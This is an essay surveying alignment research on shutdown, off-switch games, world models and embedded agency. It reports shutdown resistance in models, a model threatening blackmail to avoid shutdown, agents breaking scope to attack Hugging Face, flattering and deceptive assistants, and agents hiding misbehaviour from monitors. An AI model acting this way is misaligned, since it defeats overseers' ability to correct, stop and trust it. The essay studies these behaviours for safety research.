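Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a request to stop is evidence that an action may be bad. Suppose the system is 99% sure that an action is good, and a person who errs 10% of the time tells it to stop. By Bayes' rule, its confidence falls to about 92%. If a good action is worth +10 and a bad one −12, acting is still worth about 8, so the system ignores her. But if a bad action is worth −500, acting was worth 4.9 before the request and is worth about −32 after it, so the system stops. Such requests therefore have the most influence when the possible harm is large, as in the catastrophes that concern Thorstad.

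The system must still care about what the user wants. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) object that this approach requires an agent whose goal is to maximise the user's utility, and so seems to need a solution to alignment first. Thorstad answers that an agent can be far from fully aligned and still care enough about people not to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but drops things when he tells it to. His reply shows that imperfect alignment needn't lead to disaster, but it doesn't establish whether AI systems will resemble the dog.

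The best evidence Thorstad found is an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and announced partway through that requesting the next problem would shut the model down. The three most capable (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, all from 2025) got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to shut down. Explaining why also worked, even though the explanation was that a more capable system would replace the model, which would be wiped out. Clear requests mostly worked, but carrying on with the maths could do no real harm. Thorstad also describes a less reassuring experiment by Lynch and colleagues. Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a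 supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

### What the person can't see

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that private information can lead a system to bypass a perfectly rational person even when both want the same thing.

In a hypothetical case, a system has a software update to install, and only the system can see the results of its tests. Half the time, the tests show that the update will work on every machine, and installing it is worth +10. Otherwise, the update works only on new machines, so installing it is worth +10 if the office has new machines and −12 if it has old ones. The two are equally likely, and only the person knows which kind the office has.

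If the system always asks before installing the update, a person with old machines faces an even chance of +10 or −12, so she refuses. She agrees if she has new machines, and the average payoff overall is 5. If the system installs the update without asking whenever its tests are clean, and asks otherwise, the average rises to 7.5. In the best joint plan, the system therefore avoids her switch half the time.

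In this case the system could simply show her the test results. But the paper finds that basic measures that might be expected to help can make matters worse. It also warns that the shared payoff may not capture everything the person wants, in which case it is worrying if the system avoids shutdown to get a higher payoff. Benavoli and colleagues accept that their guarantees weaken when the person and the system hold different beliefs about the world, and leave that problem for future work.

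### Learning preferences during the work

In *online learning* of preferences, a system keeps collecting people's judgements while it works, so its goal doesn't have to be complete at the start. In Marklund and colleagues' simplified case, this could greatly reduce the information people have to supply. Designers who complete the goal in advance have to pick out a good outcome for each of a million labels, while a system that first finds out which label applies needs an answer only for that label. But the system has to ask before it does anything irreversible, and people have to be able to judge the outcomes it describes.

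In Benavoli and colleagues' version, the system repeatedly proposes an alternative to the person's current choice, sees which she prefers and updates its estimates. It could propose the alternative likely to improve her situation most, or the one she is most likely to accept. The researchers call the second strategy "corporate" because it leads to a long series of messages, and they note that companies selling pay-per-use access to language models earn more from frequent interaction.

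The form of the question also matters, because people who compare outputs for RLHF normally have to pick one, even if neither seems better overall. Suppose a user gives one app 9 for speed and 3 for privacy, and a second app 5 for speed and 8 for privacy. The first is better overall if speed gets more than about 56% of the weight; otherwise the second is better. If her weight for speed drifts between 50% and 60% from day to day, her forced choices will contradict one another.

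A system that has to read those choices as a single ranking will model her as making random errors. If it is also certain about her utility, it will stop deferring to her, although she was never irrational. Benavoli and colleagues would let her answer that the options are *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Her preferences are then *incomplete*, since they leave some pairs unranked. They prove that when this answer is available, deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives. They call current preference-based alignment "flawed from the start" because it forces people to choose. That seems too strong, since a reward model can treat contradictory answers as a sign of a close call, but the extra answer would be easy to collect.

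### An agent with no preference about when it stops

Designers can also leave an AI system's preferences incomplete on purpose, to make the system safe. Unlike with an unfinished goal, they don't intend to fill the gaps later.

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, wants agents that shut down when somebody presses a button, that don't try to prevent or cause the button press, and that otherwise pursue their goals competently. He has proved that this is difficult. Under fairly ordinary assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button isn't pressed will try to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

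The theorem assumes that the agent can rank every pair of options, but Thornley proposes agents that have preferences only between *trajectories*, or courses of events, in which shutdown comes after the same length of time. Such an agent would rather collect four coins than two before an early shutdown, and ten rather than five before a late one. It has no preference between any trajectory with an early shutdown and any with a late one.

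Having no preference is different from being indifferent. Somebody who is indifferent between two holidays will choose whichever one comes with an extra £5, but somebody torn between them may still be torn after the offer. If an agent were indifferent between early and late shutdown, one extra coin for shutting down late would give it a reason to resist early shutdown. Thornley proposes an agent that has no preference between the two, so that no number of extra coins would give it a reason to resist.

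To train this pattern, Thornley and colleagues place an agent in a small grid with coins and a button that delays shutdown. The agent plays the same grid many times. In round i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a counts the earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in that length. Dividing by m removes the advantage of a longer life with more coins. The other factor rewards variety. With λ = 0.9, two lengths and two long rounds already played, a perfect third round earns 0.9 if it is long and about 1.11 if it is short. The agent can't remember earlier rounds, so it can't take turns, and the best it can do is choose each length half the time. Thornley and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises this reward chooses evenly among the available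 lengths and collects as much as possible in each.

### How the training has worked so far

The first experiments used nine simple grids, and the agents did not need many more rounds to learn the pattern than agents with an ordinary reward needed to learn to collect coins. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, then trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 unfamiliar ones. They measured *usefulness*, the share of available coin value that an agent collects given the length it chose, and *neutrality*, which is 1 when an agent picks two lengths equally often and 0 when it always picks the same one.

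With two standard training algorithms, the agents scored 0.74 and 0.75 on usefulness and 0.75 and 0.77 on neutrality. They scored 11% and 18% higher on usefulness than agents with an ordinary reward, perhaps because random choices made them less likely to memorise the training grids. A language model that chose among five written options scored 1.0 on usefulness and 0.96 on neutrality.

A forum summary of the work, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, reports results more directly relevant to safety. The researchers let language models pay a cost to influence when shutdown would occur, a choice their training hadn't covered. The average probability of paying fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The share of prompts on which paying was the most likely choice fell from 0.59 to 0.01 for Qwen and from 0.53 to zero for Llama. This is a large change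 from training on a different task, but a neutral agent would never pay. A model with a 0.30 probability of paying at each of ten independent opportunities would pay at least once about 97% of the time.

Thornley argues that the agent tosses a coin over its own shutdown only where it controls exactly when it shuts down, in answer to the worry that such an agent is unsafe. Outside the grid, its actions only change the odds of each shutdown time. Together with some further conditions, the trained pattern then implies a rule called *Neutrality+*, under which the agent adds up how well an action would turn out for each possible shutdown time and ignores how likely each time is.

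For example, suppose an agent would achieve 2 if shutdown comes early and 10 if it comes late, with equal chances. It could spend 1 unit of effort jamming the button, which would cut the chance of early shutdown to 1%. An ordinary maximiser compares the expected results, 6 without jamming and 8.92 with it, and jams the button. A neutral agent compares the unweighted sums, 2 + 10 = 12 without jamming and 1 + 9 = 10 with it, and leaves the button alone.

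Thorstad objects that this sacrifices too much performance. In a grid with a coin worth 2 within reach and a coin worth 4 that requires the delay button, a trained agent averages 3 where an ordinary one gets 4. If the second coin is worth 1,000, the trained agent averages 501 but still gets a perfect usefulness score, because the score compares its result only with the best possible in the length it chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that expected coins would better match the everyday meaning of "useful", but an agent that maximised them would prefer to stay on longer. Outside the grid, the loss would be greatest in jobs that legitimately require staying on. If a flat battery counts as shutdown, a neutral delivery robot has no reason to make a detour to recharge, so its designers would have to make charging a task in itself.

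### Putting obedience first

Benavoli and colleagues treat shutdown as an assistance game in which the person's instruction comes with the task. The simplest design gives the system a bonus for obeying. If the bonus is 100 and each remaining task is worth 10, the system obeys when nine tasks are left but evades shutdown when eleven are. Any finite bonus fails if the list of tasks is long enough. An infinite bonus also fails, because infinity plus 2 equals infinity plus 9, so the system can no longer distinguish good work from bad.

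Ordinary numbers have the *Archimedean* property, which means that enough copies of any positive amount will add up to more than any larger amount. *Non-Archimedean* preferences lack this property, so no number of finished tasks can outweigh disobedience. Benavoli and colleagues get this effect with a *lexicographic* utility, which works like alphabetical order. The system first compares options by whether they obey the instruction, and compares their value for the task only when they tie on obedience.

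They would build this priority in because learning it from people's choices is unreliable. If the training data doesn't record whether the person wanted a shutdown at the time, the system learns whichever answer was more common and applies it in every case.

The title of their paper says that safety "requires" such preferences, but the argument shows this only for a model where the value of obeying is added to the value of the task and the number of tasks has no limit. Thornley's agents reach a similar goal in a different way. Strict priorities also work badly under uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a robot with an absolute rule against killing could never drive a car, since every trip carries some risk. They think shutdown is easier because the instruction is clear, but a similar problem could return if the system ranks actions by their *chance* of obeying. It could always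 check its connection to the button once more, and under strict priority the tiny increase in that chance would come before any amount of useful work.

### What people have to supply

All these designs replace part of the specification with human judgement, which has to be available when the system needs it. A person can't approve each decision of a system that makes thousands a second. Stopping a system can also be dangerous. Pilots can safely switch off an autopilot because one of them is there to fly the plane.

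The supervisor's judgement must also be competent, and the 45% limit in the off-switch example is misleadingly high because the bad case is worth only −12. If it is worth −L instead, deferring is better than switching off only when her error rate is below 10/(10 + L), which is 1% for a loss of 990. A system that knows its supervisor errs more often than this will safely do nothing, but one that overestimates her will proceed when she mistakenly approves. Keeping her well informed may also have a drawback. In one economic model that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe, an agent gathers less information when its principal knows enough to overrule it.

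Finally, the judgement has to be the person's own. If the system has flattered her or worn her down until she approves everything, deferring to her in the original example is worth −1, the same as acting without her. Spizzirri's users are in this position because they are so attached to their assistant that they consent to almost anything. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person has no reason to deceive a system that serves only her, but they expect deception once several people and systems are involved. An agent that is neutral about shutdown requires less from people, since they can stop it without teaching it their values. Somebody still has to notice that it should stop and reach the button before anyone who would misuse it.

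## Whether a capable system already knows what the specification leaves out

Supervisors would have less to do if a capable system learned the missing knowledge by itself. A robot that can carry boxes through a crowded house has presumably learned a good deal about vases, and one that takes spoken orders must have learned something about the people who give them. Designers could then write a short specification that refers to what the system has already learned. This works only if capability brings the relevant knowledge and people can find that knowledge, understand it and get the system to act on it.

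### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent machine could react to whatever it meets without representing it internally. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that is good at a wide enough range of multi-step tasks must have learned a predictive model of the world, even if nobody built one in.

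The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The *goal depth* n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The *failure rate* δ is the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of success can fall below that of the best possible policy, for any goal up to depth n. If the best policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 achieves it at least 60% of the time.

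The proof uses goals that the agent can meet in either of two ways. Suppose a robot pushes a trolley over a doorstep, and each time the box on it falls off with an unknown probability p. The robot can meet its goal by turning left at the start and then crossing the doorstep 50 times with the box falling at most k times, or by turning right at the start and crossing 50 times with the box falling more than k times. The turn has no effect on the box, so a competent robot chooses the turn paired with the likelier result. If p is 0.3, it turns right for every k up to 14 and left from 15 upwards. An observer who sees only the first turn for each k can infer that p is about 15/50 without looking inside the robot. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model.

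Each crossing adds two subgoals and the first turn adds one, so 50 crossings make a goal of depth 101. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate satisfies

|estimate − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

When p is 0.5, the error for a perfect agent at depth 101 is at most √(0.5/100), or about 0.07. For an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy (δ = 0.9), the bound is 0.22 at the same depth and 0.02 at a depth of 10,001. Even an agent that often fails at very long tasks must therefore have an accurate model, provided its success rate stays at least a fixed fraction of the best possible rate.

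The method was tested in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most 5 possible outcomes. Ten agents trained at each of eleven levels of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps, and a simplified version of the method recovered each agent's model from its choices. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. Increasing the depth to 600 reduced the error for the most experienced agents only to 0.031, presumably because most of the remaining error was in what the agents themselves had learned.

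The procedure worked well on average even though agents at every level of experience failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. That is encouraging for other cases where the assumption doesn't hold. But the researchers built these agents with explicit world models, so the test shows that the procedure can find a model that is known to be there. The claim about agents without a built-in model depends on the proof.

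Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. If the theorem carries over to real systems, a developer who has trained such an agent has already done the work of learning that model, and needn't count it as extra work required for alignment.

### Rare and irreversible events

The error bound is much less reassuring for unlikely events. For a perfect agent, it comes to:

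| True probability | Depth 101 | Depth 1,001 | Depth 10,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.071 | 0.022 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 0.042 | 0.013 | 0.004 |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.0004 |

At depth 101, the error bound for an event with a probability of 0.01 is 0.014. This is larger than the probability, so an estimate of zero is consistent with the theorem.

In the trolley example, a box that falls once in a hundred crossings has a 61% chance of surviving all 50, so the robot turns left even when k is 0. A perfect robot makes the same choices on these goals for every fall probability p from zero to about 1.4%, so the procedure records all of those probabilities as zero. Distinguishing an accident that happens once in a million crossings from one that never happens would require goals with about 693,000 crossings.

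Richens and colleagues accept that an agent with a limited horizon or a non-zero failure rate need not learn every low-probability transition. This doesn't matter for most purposes, but a large enough fleet of robots encounters one-in-a-million accidents every day, and the robots could be excellent at fairly long tasks without having those accidents in their world models.

The theorem also doesn't cover irreversible events. It assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, and its proof requires the agent to attempt the same transition many times. A broken vase stays broken, so the agent can't return to the earlier state and break it again, and the theorem doesn't strictly apply to a house that contains a vase. A real system would probably learn about breakage from similar objects or from things people have written, but whether it then knows what would happen to this vase depends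 on how well it generalises, which the theorem doesn't address.

It also matters which goals the agent is good at. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, doubt that any realistic agent is competent at every goal. They prove that if an agent isn't optimal and chooses only by its goal and its present state, for any failure rate below 1 there is some sufficiently deep goal at which it does worse. One plausible reason is that small shortfalls multiply. An agent that does 99% as well as possible at each stage of a task does 37% as well over a hundred stages, and less than 1% as well over five hundred.

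Lu and colleagues examine one transition at a time and show that if an agent does well on goals that depend on a particular transition, it must have a good estimate of that transition. For an agent that shops online, the important transitions might be logging in and submitting the checkout form. The agent can succeed even if its model of everything else is completely wrong.

This seems to me the weakest point in the hope that capability supplies what the specification omits.

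A system's score doesn't depend on anything the specification leaves out. A robot that people have only asked to deliver boxes needs to know about vases only where they slow it down, so its skill at deliveries is poor evidence that it knows how vases break. Skill at a wide range of tasks, including some that involve handling vases, is much better evidence.

Lu and colleagues also offer a procedure for certifying that an agent knows a given transition. The version in the paper's main text takes the transition's true probability as an input. It can therefore confirm that an agent knows what people already know, but it is less helpful when people don't know the probability themselves.

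### Short goals, random choices and hidden states

Agents that pursue only immediate goals need no such model. Richens and colleagues' Theorem 2 covers agents that must reach their goal directly after their first action. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to succeed. If two corridors are equally likely to lead to the kitchen, it can take either, whether they lead there every time or one time in fifty. Even if its choices are optimal, they may not narrow down those probabilities at all. Developers who restrict a system to one-step tasks for safety therefore can't infer from its success that it understands the consequences of its actions.

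The original theorem assumes an agent that never randomises and always sees the true state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions. For agents that randomise, the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent allowed to do half as well as possible could choose at random on every either-or goal and reveal nothing about its world model. The error bound is also looser, rising from 0.07 to about 0.11 for a perfect agent at depth 101 and a probability of 0.5.

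Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. In the trolley example, 15 falls in 50 crossings can occur in more than two trillion orders, and the original proof treats each order as a separate way to succeed. Cifuentes needs only two alternatives, such as the box falling r times in a row or staying on s times in a row. The agent's choice shows whether pʳ or (1 − p)ˢ is larger. For agents that don't randomise, the error then shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than the general bound in the original theorem.

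The result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that an agent can achieve these goals by wandering at random after its first move, so it only has to know which of the two outcomes is more likely. The goals refer to the real states, and the agent may achieve one without ever finding out. If the goals refer to what the agent *observes*, an optimal agent may not need to know the underlying world at all. That exception matters in practice because people usually train and test systems on what they can observe.

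Adapting to a changed environment takes still more knowledge. Suppose a warning light and a pump always change together. An agent can be optimal at every goal in its present environment without knowing which causes the other, but it needs to know this if somebody replaces the light. Richens and Everitt showed in earlier work that an agent able to adapt to enough such changes must have learned a causal model.

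People have long cited the *good regulator theorem* of Conant and Ashby (1970) for a similar conclusion, that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby then interpret the policy itself as the model. But a policy that takes the same action in every state is also deterministic. Under their interpretation, a valve welded half open would count as a model of a boiler if half open were the best setting, even though nobody could use the valve to predict the boiler's behavior. The 2025 theorem proves more because it recovers actual probabilities.

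### From the agent's knowledge to human concepts

Richens and colleagues hope that people will extract world models from capable agents and use them for safety, for instance as the verifier's model in guaranteed safe AI. Extracting the model takes a few thousand estimates in their 20-state environment. But a room with thirty objects, each in one of two positions, has about a billion states and more than 10¹⁸ possible transitions for every action. That is too many to estimate one at a time, so a practical method would have to exploit structure that the theorem doesn't use.

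Even a method that needed few resources would leave the problem of translation. The procedure requires somebody to name the state, the action and the outcome, so people can ask only about events they can describe. The states in an artificial environment are already numbered, but a real system might track something that matters a great deal to people and matches no word they would think to use.

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center named this problem *eliciting latent knowledge*. In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people check on it through a camera. A thief might take the diamond and leave the camera showing it still in place. The system predicts what happens in the vault in great detail, so its world model may well represent the theft, but the people see only the camera's picture.

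Developers could train a second component, a *reporter*, to answer questions about what the system knows, using cases where they are sure of the answer. Two different reporters would pass this training. One translates the system's knowledge into plain language, and the other reports what a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers differ only when people are deceived, which is when the answer matters. More training examples of the same kind won't distinguish between them, and the reporter that imitates human beliefs may be easier to learn.

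Richens and colleagues infer an agent's knowledge from its choices, so the agent never has to answer a question. This gets around the problem only if people first have an agent that is competent at goals about the diamond itself. If they judge its success by the camera, they may get an agent that is competent at goals about the picture, and its choices will then reveal the probabilities of pictures. This is Cifuentes's exception for goals about observations.

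The essay *My decomposition of the alignment problem* adds that the translation has to keep working as the system learns. A system may reorganise its world model, and a goal that pointed to a variable in the old model may then point to nothing, or to the wrong thing. The essay also notes that before a system has a world model, its designers can rely only on measures that don't depend on the details of human values, such as impact penalties and mild optimisation. Once it has one, they can try to point to the system's own model of what people want.

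### Language models and the old specification worry

Language models make the translation look easier, since they learn from human writing and produce ordinary language. Earlier writers on AI risk had expected it to be very hard to produce any explicit function that ranks outcomes roughly as people would. In a 2023 essay, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 could already predict whether people would approve of an outcome in a great many situations, about as well as an ordinary person could. Developers can consult such a model directly. Barnett took this as evidence that specifying human values is easier than those writers had thought, though he didn't claim that the model cares about the values it describes.

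A reward based on a language model's judgements still has to contain the information that the theorem of Marklund and colleagues requires, but most of it comes from text that people wrote for other reasons. A large model's training text is vastly bigger than the 0.3 megabytes in the earlier worked example, although only part of it bears on what people value. The designers could contribute as little as a short instruction to consult the model. Barnett therefore seems largely right about the effort needed to write a specification.

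A language model whose judgment is good enough for conversation may still be too unreliable to guide a powerful search. Suppose the model approves every good plan and wrongly approves one bad plan in 10,000. If one plan in ten is good, as with everyday chores, about 99.9% of the plans it approves are good. If only one plan in a million is good, as might be true of plans to cure a disease, about 1% are. A search that optimizes for the model's approval would do worse still, because it would find more of the bad plans that the model wrongly approves. Großmann mentions a related proposal, that a model should reflect how a person weighs different considerations and not merely predict which option she would choose. A model that has learned only the choices has less information for judging a plan that resembles nothing in its training.

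Yudkowsky objects on different grounds. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, he worried about what a system's goal contains. His objection, usually shortened to "knowing is not caring," is that a system can understand human values perfectly well without having them as its goal.

Barnett's and Yudkowsky's positions are more compatible than their argument suggests. Barnett addresses the difficulty of obtaining a good description of human values, while Yudkowsky addresses the difficulty of making a system pursue what is described. If Barnett is right, designers no longer have to write the description from scratch, but they still have to make the system act on it.

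### Knowing the limits and ignoring them

*My decomposition of the alignment problem* describes an AI system as three parts: a world model, a general search for plans, and a *targeting process* that turns something in the world model into the goal of the search. In this view, alignment depends mostly on the targeting process. Better knowledge of people improves the goal if the targeting process uses it well. But the search uses the same knowledge whatever the goal, so a system with a bad goal would also get better at predicting what its supervisors will notice.

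An incident in July 2026 shows that a system can recognise a limit and still break it. AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of its control and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and two outside research firms published reports on the attack on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), one of these reports, describes a hack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Its investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days.

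Großmann quotes METR as reporting that agents recognised the attack was not what anybody intended but carried on. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope", but that the task was impossible, its peers were taking part and they should continue.

The agent said in plain English that the attack was outside what its operators had authorised, but it did not act on that knowledge. Extracting and translating its knowledge were therefore not the obstacle, and the fact itself was far simpler than a judgement about human values in general. A more detailed statement of the intended scope might have made the boundary clearer, but the agent had already recognised that the attack fell outside it.

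The evidence is limited because an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour, and six days is a short time to study a large incident. Knowledge does sometimes influence action. In the shutdown experiments that Thorstad describes, clear instructions mostly worked, but the models lost little by following them, whereas the agent in the July incident believed that it couldn't finish its task within the rules. Knowledge of what people want may restrain a system least reliably when it conflicts with the result that training has rewarded.

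Developers can train a system to act on what it knows about the specification's omissions, but training can also fail to convey the intended goal. Großmann describes *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. For example, an agent trained where somebody was always checking may have learned to respect its operators' intentions only when it is being checked.

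Developers could also have a separate monitor read the agents' reasoning and stop any agent that writes that it is exceeding its scope. In July, the monitor would have had such statements to detect. But Großmann cites research in which training against such monitors encouraged agents to conceal their misbehaviour, and other work in which monitoring became less reliable when agents knew about it. Developers who want to keep reading what agents know therefore have a reason not to penalise them for writing it down.

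## Acting safely on a world model known to be incomplete

Even a system that acts on everything it knows will run into things its world model leaves out. A robot in a house is only one of the many objects in it, and its memory can't hold every detail of the house. To be safe anyway, the robot needs a way of choosing actions that doesn't depend on its model being right, but the usual mathematics of learning and choice depends on something close to that.

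### An agent smaller than its world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) write in *Embedded Agency* that an agent larger than its environment could hold an exact model of it and think through every possible course of action. If the agent wasn't sure which environment it was in, it could keep a full model of each candidate. An *embedded* agent, which is part of its environment, can't do these things in any straightforward way. For example, a robot's perfect model of the house it is in would have to include the robot in every detail, and that part of the model alone would be as big as the robot.

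A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses about its environment and gives each a prior probability. It then shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predict its observations best. *Realizability* is the assumption that the true environment is on the list with a probability above zero.

Even without this assumption, a Bayesian agent predicts nearly as well as the best hypothesis it has, though that hypothesis may still be a bad one. Demski and Garrabrant suggest thinking of the hypotheses as experts whom the agent trusts to different degrees. We can measure a predictor's loss on each outcome as its surprise in bits, log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave that outcome. If an expert starts with a probability of 1/1,024, the agent's total loss will never exceed that expert's by more than log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, however many predictions they make.

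Most other guarantees no longer hold. The agent's probabilities may be badly calibrated, it may mistake causes, and its beliefs may swing back and forth forever. Suppose an agent thinks a coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, when in fact it is fair. More data will make the agent more confident, but both of its hypotheses are wrong. After 10,000 tosses, it would be ordinary to see 100 more heads than tails, which would give the agent odds of more than 10³⁶ to 1 in favour of the 70% hypothesis. A later surplus of tails will make it equally sure of the 30% hypothesis.

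An incomplete world model puts decisions at more risk than predictions, because the 10-bit bound covers only what the agent observes and not what would have happened if it had acted differently. The best-known idealised agent, AIXI, considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. According to Demski and Garrabrant, the existing proofs that AIXI *acts* well all assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is one of those AIXI considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that because AIXI is itself uncomputable, an environment that contains a second AIXI may not be among those the first considers.

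Ordinary learners can also make false assumptions about each other. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a game in which Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may not itself belong to the class. If Alice uses such a strategy, Bob's assumption is false. Demski and Garrabrant compare such problems to mapping an unfinished road when the builders will see the map and deliberately build something different, in which case adding detail won't make the map accurate.

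### How a wrong model can confirm itself

A wrong model does less damage if experience corrects it. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose experience doesn't correct their models, because their own actions determine what they see.

The *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, a concept from economics, applies to an agent with a limited class of models, none of which is true. The agent settles on the model that best fits the data its actions produce, then takes the action that looks best under that model. An action is an equilibrium if it looks best under the model that best fits the data produced by always taking it. A broader set, the *rationalizable* actions, also includes those that an agent may keep cycling through.

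In the paper's main example, an assistant can either agree with a user's mistaken claim or correct it. People approve of agreement with probability p_S and of honesty with probability p_H. But each of the assistant's models contains a single number θ. It predicts approval with probability θ for agreeing and 1 − θ for being honest, so the assistant can't conceive of people who like both. If it agrees in a share π of its answers, its best-fitting model has

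θ = π × p_S + (1 − π) × (1 − p_H),

and it prefers to agree when θ is above 0.5. Some invented approval rates show what follows:

| Approval of agreement | Approval of honesty | If it always agrees | If it is always honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | θ = 0.3, so it becomes honest | θ = 0.2, so it stays honest |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | θ = 0.6, so it keeps agreeing | θ = 0.2, so it stays honest |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | θ = 0.3, so it becomes honest | θ = 0.6, so it starts agreeing |
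| 0.8 | 0.3 | θ = 0.8, so it keeps agreeing | θ = 0.7, so it starts agreeing |

In the second row, people prefer honesty, and an assistant with a correct model would learn to be honest, but this one can remain a flatterer indefinitely. Because agreement earns approval 60% of the time, it infers that honesty would earn approval only 40% of the time, and it never tries honesty often enough to find out otherwise. In the third row, it switches back and forth between the two. Honesty is the only possible result when people approve of honesty more than half the time *and* approve of agreement less than half the time.

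Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on models from six families, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. Each model made 50 choices in a row and saw the results of its last ten. The researchers tested a grid of 100 combinations of the two approval rates, ten times each. The models were almost always honest where the theory predicts honesty. Outcomes varied a lot from run to run when both rates were high, and the models switched most often when both were low.

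In a second game, an honest action earned 10 points, while deception earned 100 if it succeeded and lost 100 if it was caught. Deception has the higher expected score when the chance of getting caught is below 45%. Some models had a system prompt implying that this chance was at most 10%. They deceived nearly every time, even when the researchers caught them nearly every time. Other models, led to believe that the chance was at least 90%, almost never deceived, even when nobody ever caught them.

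These experiments are consistent with the theory, but other explanations also fit. The researchers didn't retrain the models, so any learning took place within the prompt. A simple habit of repeating what has just worked and switching after a failure would also cause frequent switching when both approval rates are low. In the deception game, the models may have given the system prompt more weight than ten lines of results, rather than being unable to represent a higher risk. The example of the flatterer also depends on a very crude model class. An assistant that could track the two approval rates separately, and sometimes tried both answers, would avoid this failure.

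Xu and colleagues recommend "subjective model engineering", which means designing a system's beliefs so that unsafe actions never look worthwhile to it. In the deception game, designers would prevent the system from believing that the risk of getting caught is below 45%. To do this, they must know beforehand which belief matters. A more general remedy is to make the system pessimistic about whatever it can't rule out.

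### Choosing by the worst case

Suppose a gamble pays 10 with a probability known only to be between 0.2 and 0.9, and the alternative is a sure 4. The gamble is worth between 2 and 9 on average. A *worst-case rule* compares the lowest value of each option, 2 against 4, and selects the sure 4. It would select the gamble only if the lowest possible probability were above 0.4, and raising the highest from 0.9 to 1 would make no difference.

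A Bayesian agent must first turn the range into a single probability. If it treats every value in the range as equally likely, it gets 0.55, values the gamble at 5.5 and accepts. Accepting is a good choice if that assumption is roughly right. But if an adversary chooses new odds each round, the agent may average 2, and earlier wins are no evidence about the next round.

The range also helps with embeddedness. The statement "the chance is between 0.2 and 0.9" can be true even if whatever sets the odds is far too complicated for the agent to model. The agent's list only needs to include a true partial description of the environment, not the true environment itself. This is the central idea of *infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020. An outside verifier uses a conservative model in much the same way, but here the agent itself judges its options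 by their worst case. Some realizability is still required, since at least one partial description must be true, but this is much easier to satisfy because a vaguer description is more likely to be true.

A plain worst-case rule has a flaw that infra-Bayesianism fixes. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Somebody draws a ball, and the agent wins 1 point if it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent must bet on red or black and wins 1 point if the bet is right. Before the draw, a plan to bet on black has exactly a 60 in 90 chance of winning, because it wins if the ball is black or yellow. A plan to bet on red wins if the ball is red or yellow, so its chance could be as low as 30 in 90 if there are no yellow balls. An agent following the worst-case rule therefore plans to bet on black.

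Now the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow. If it updates the probabilities within each possible urn in the ordinary way, red has a chance of at least a third, while black may have no chance. Under the same rule, the agent now prefers red and abandons its plan.

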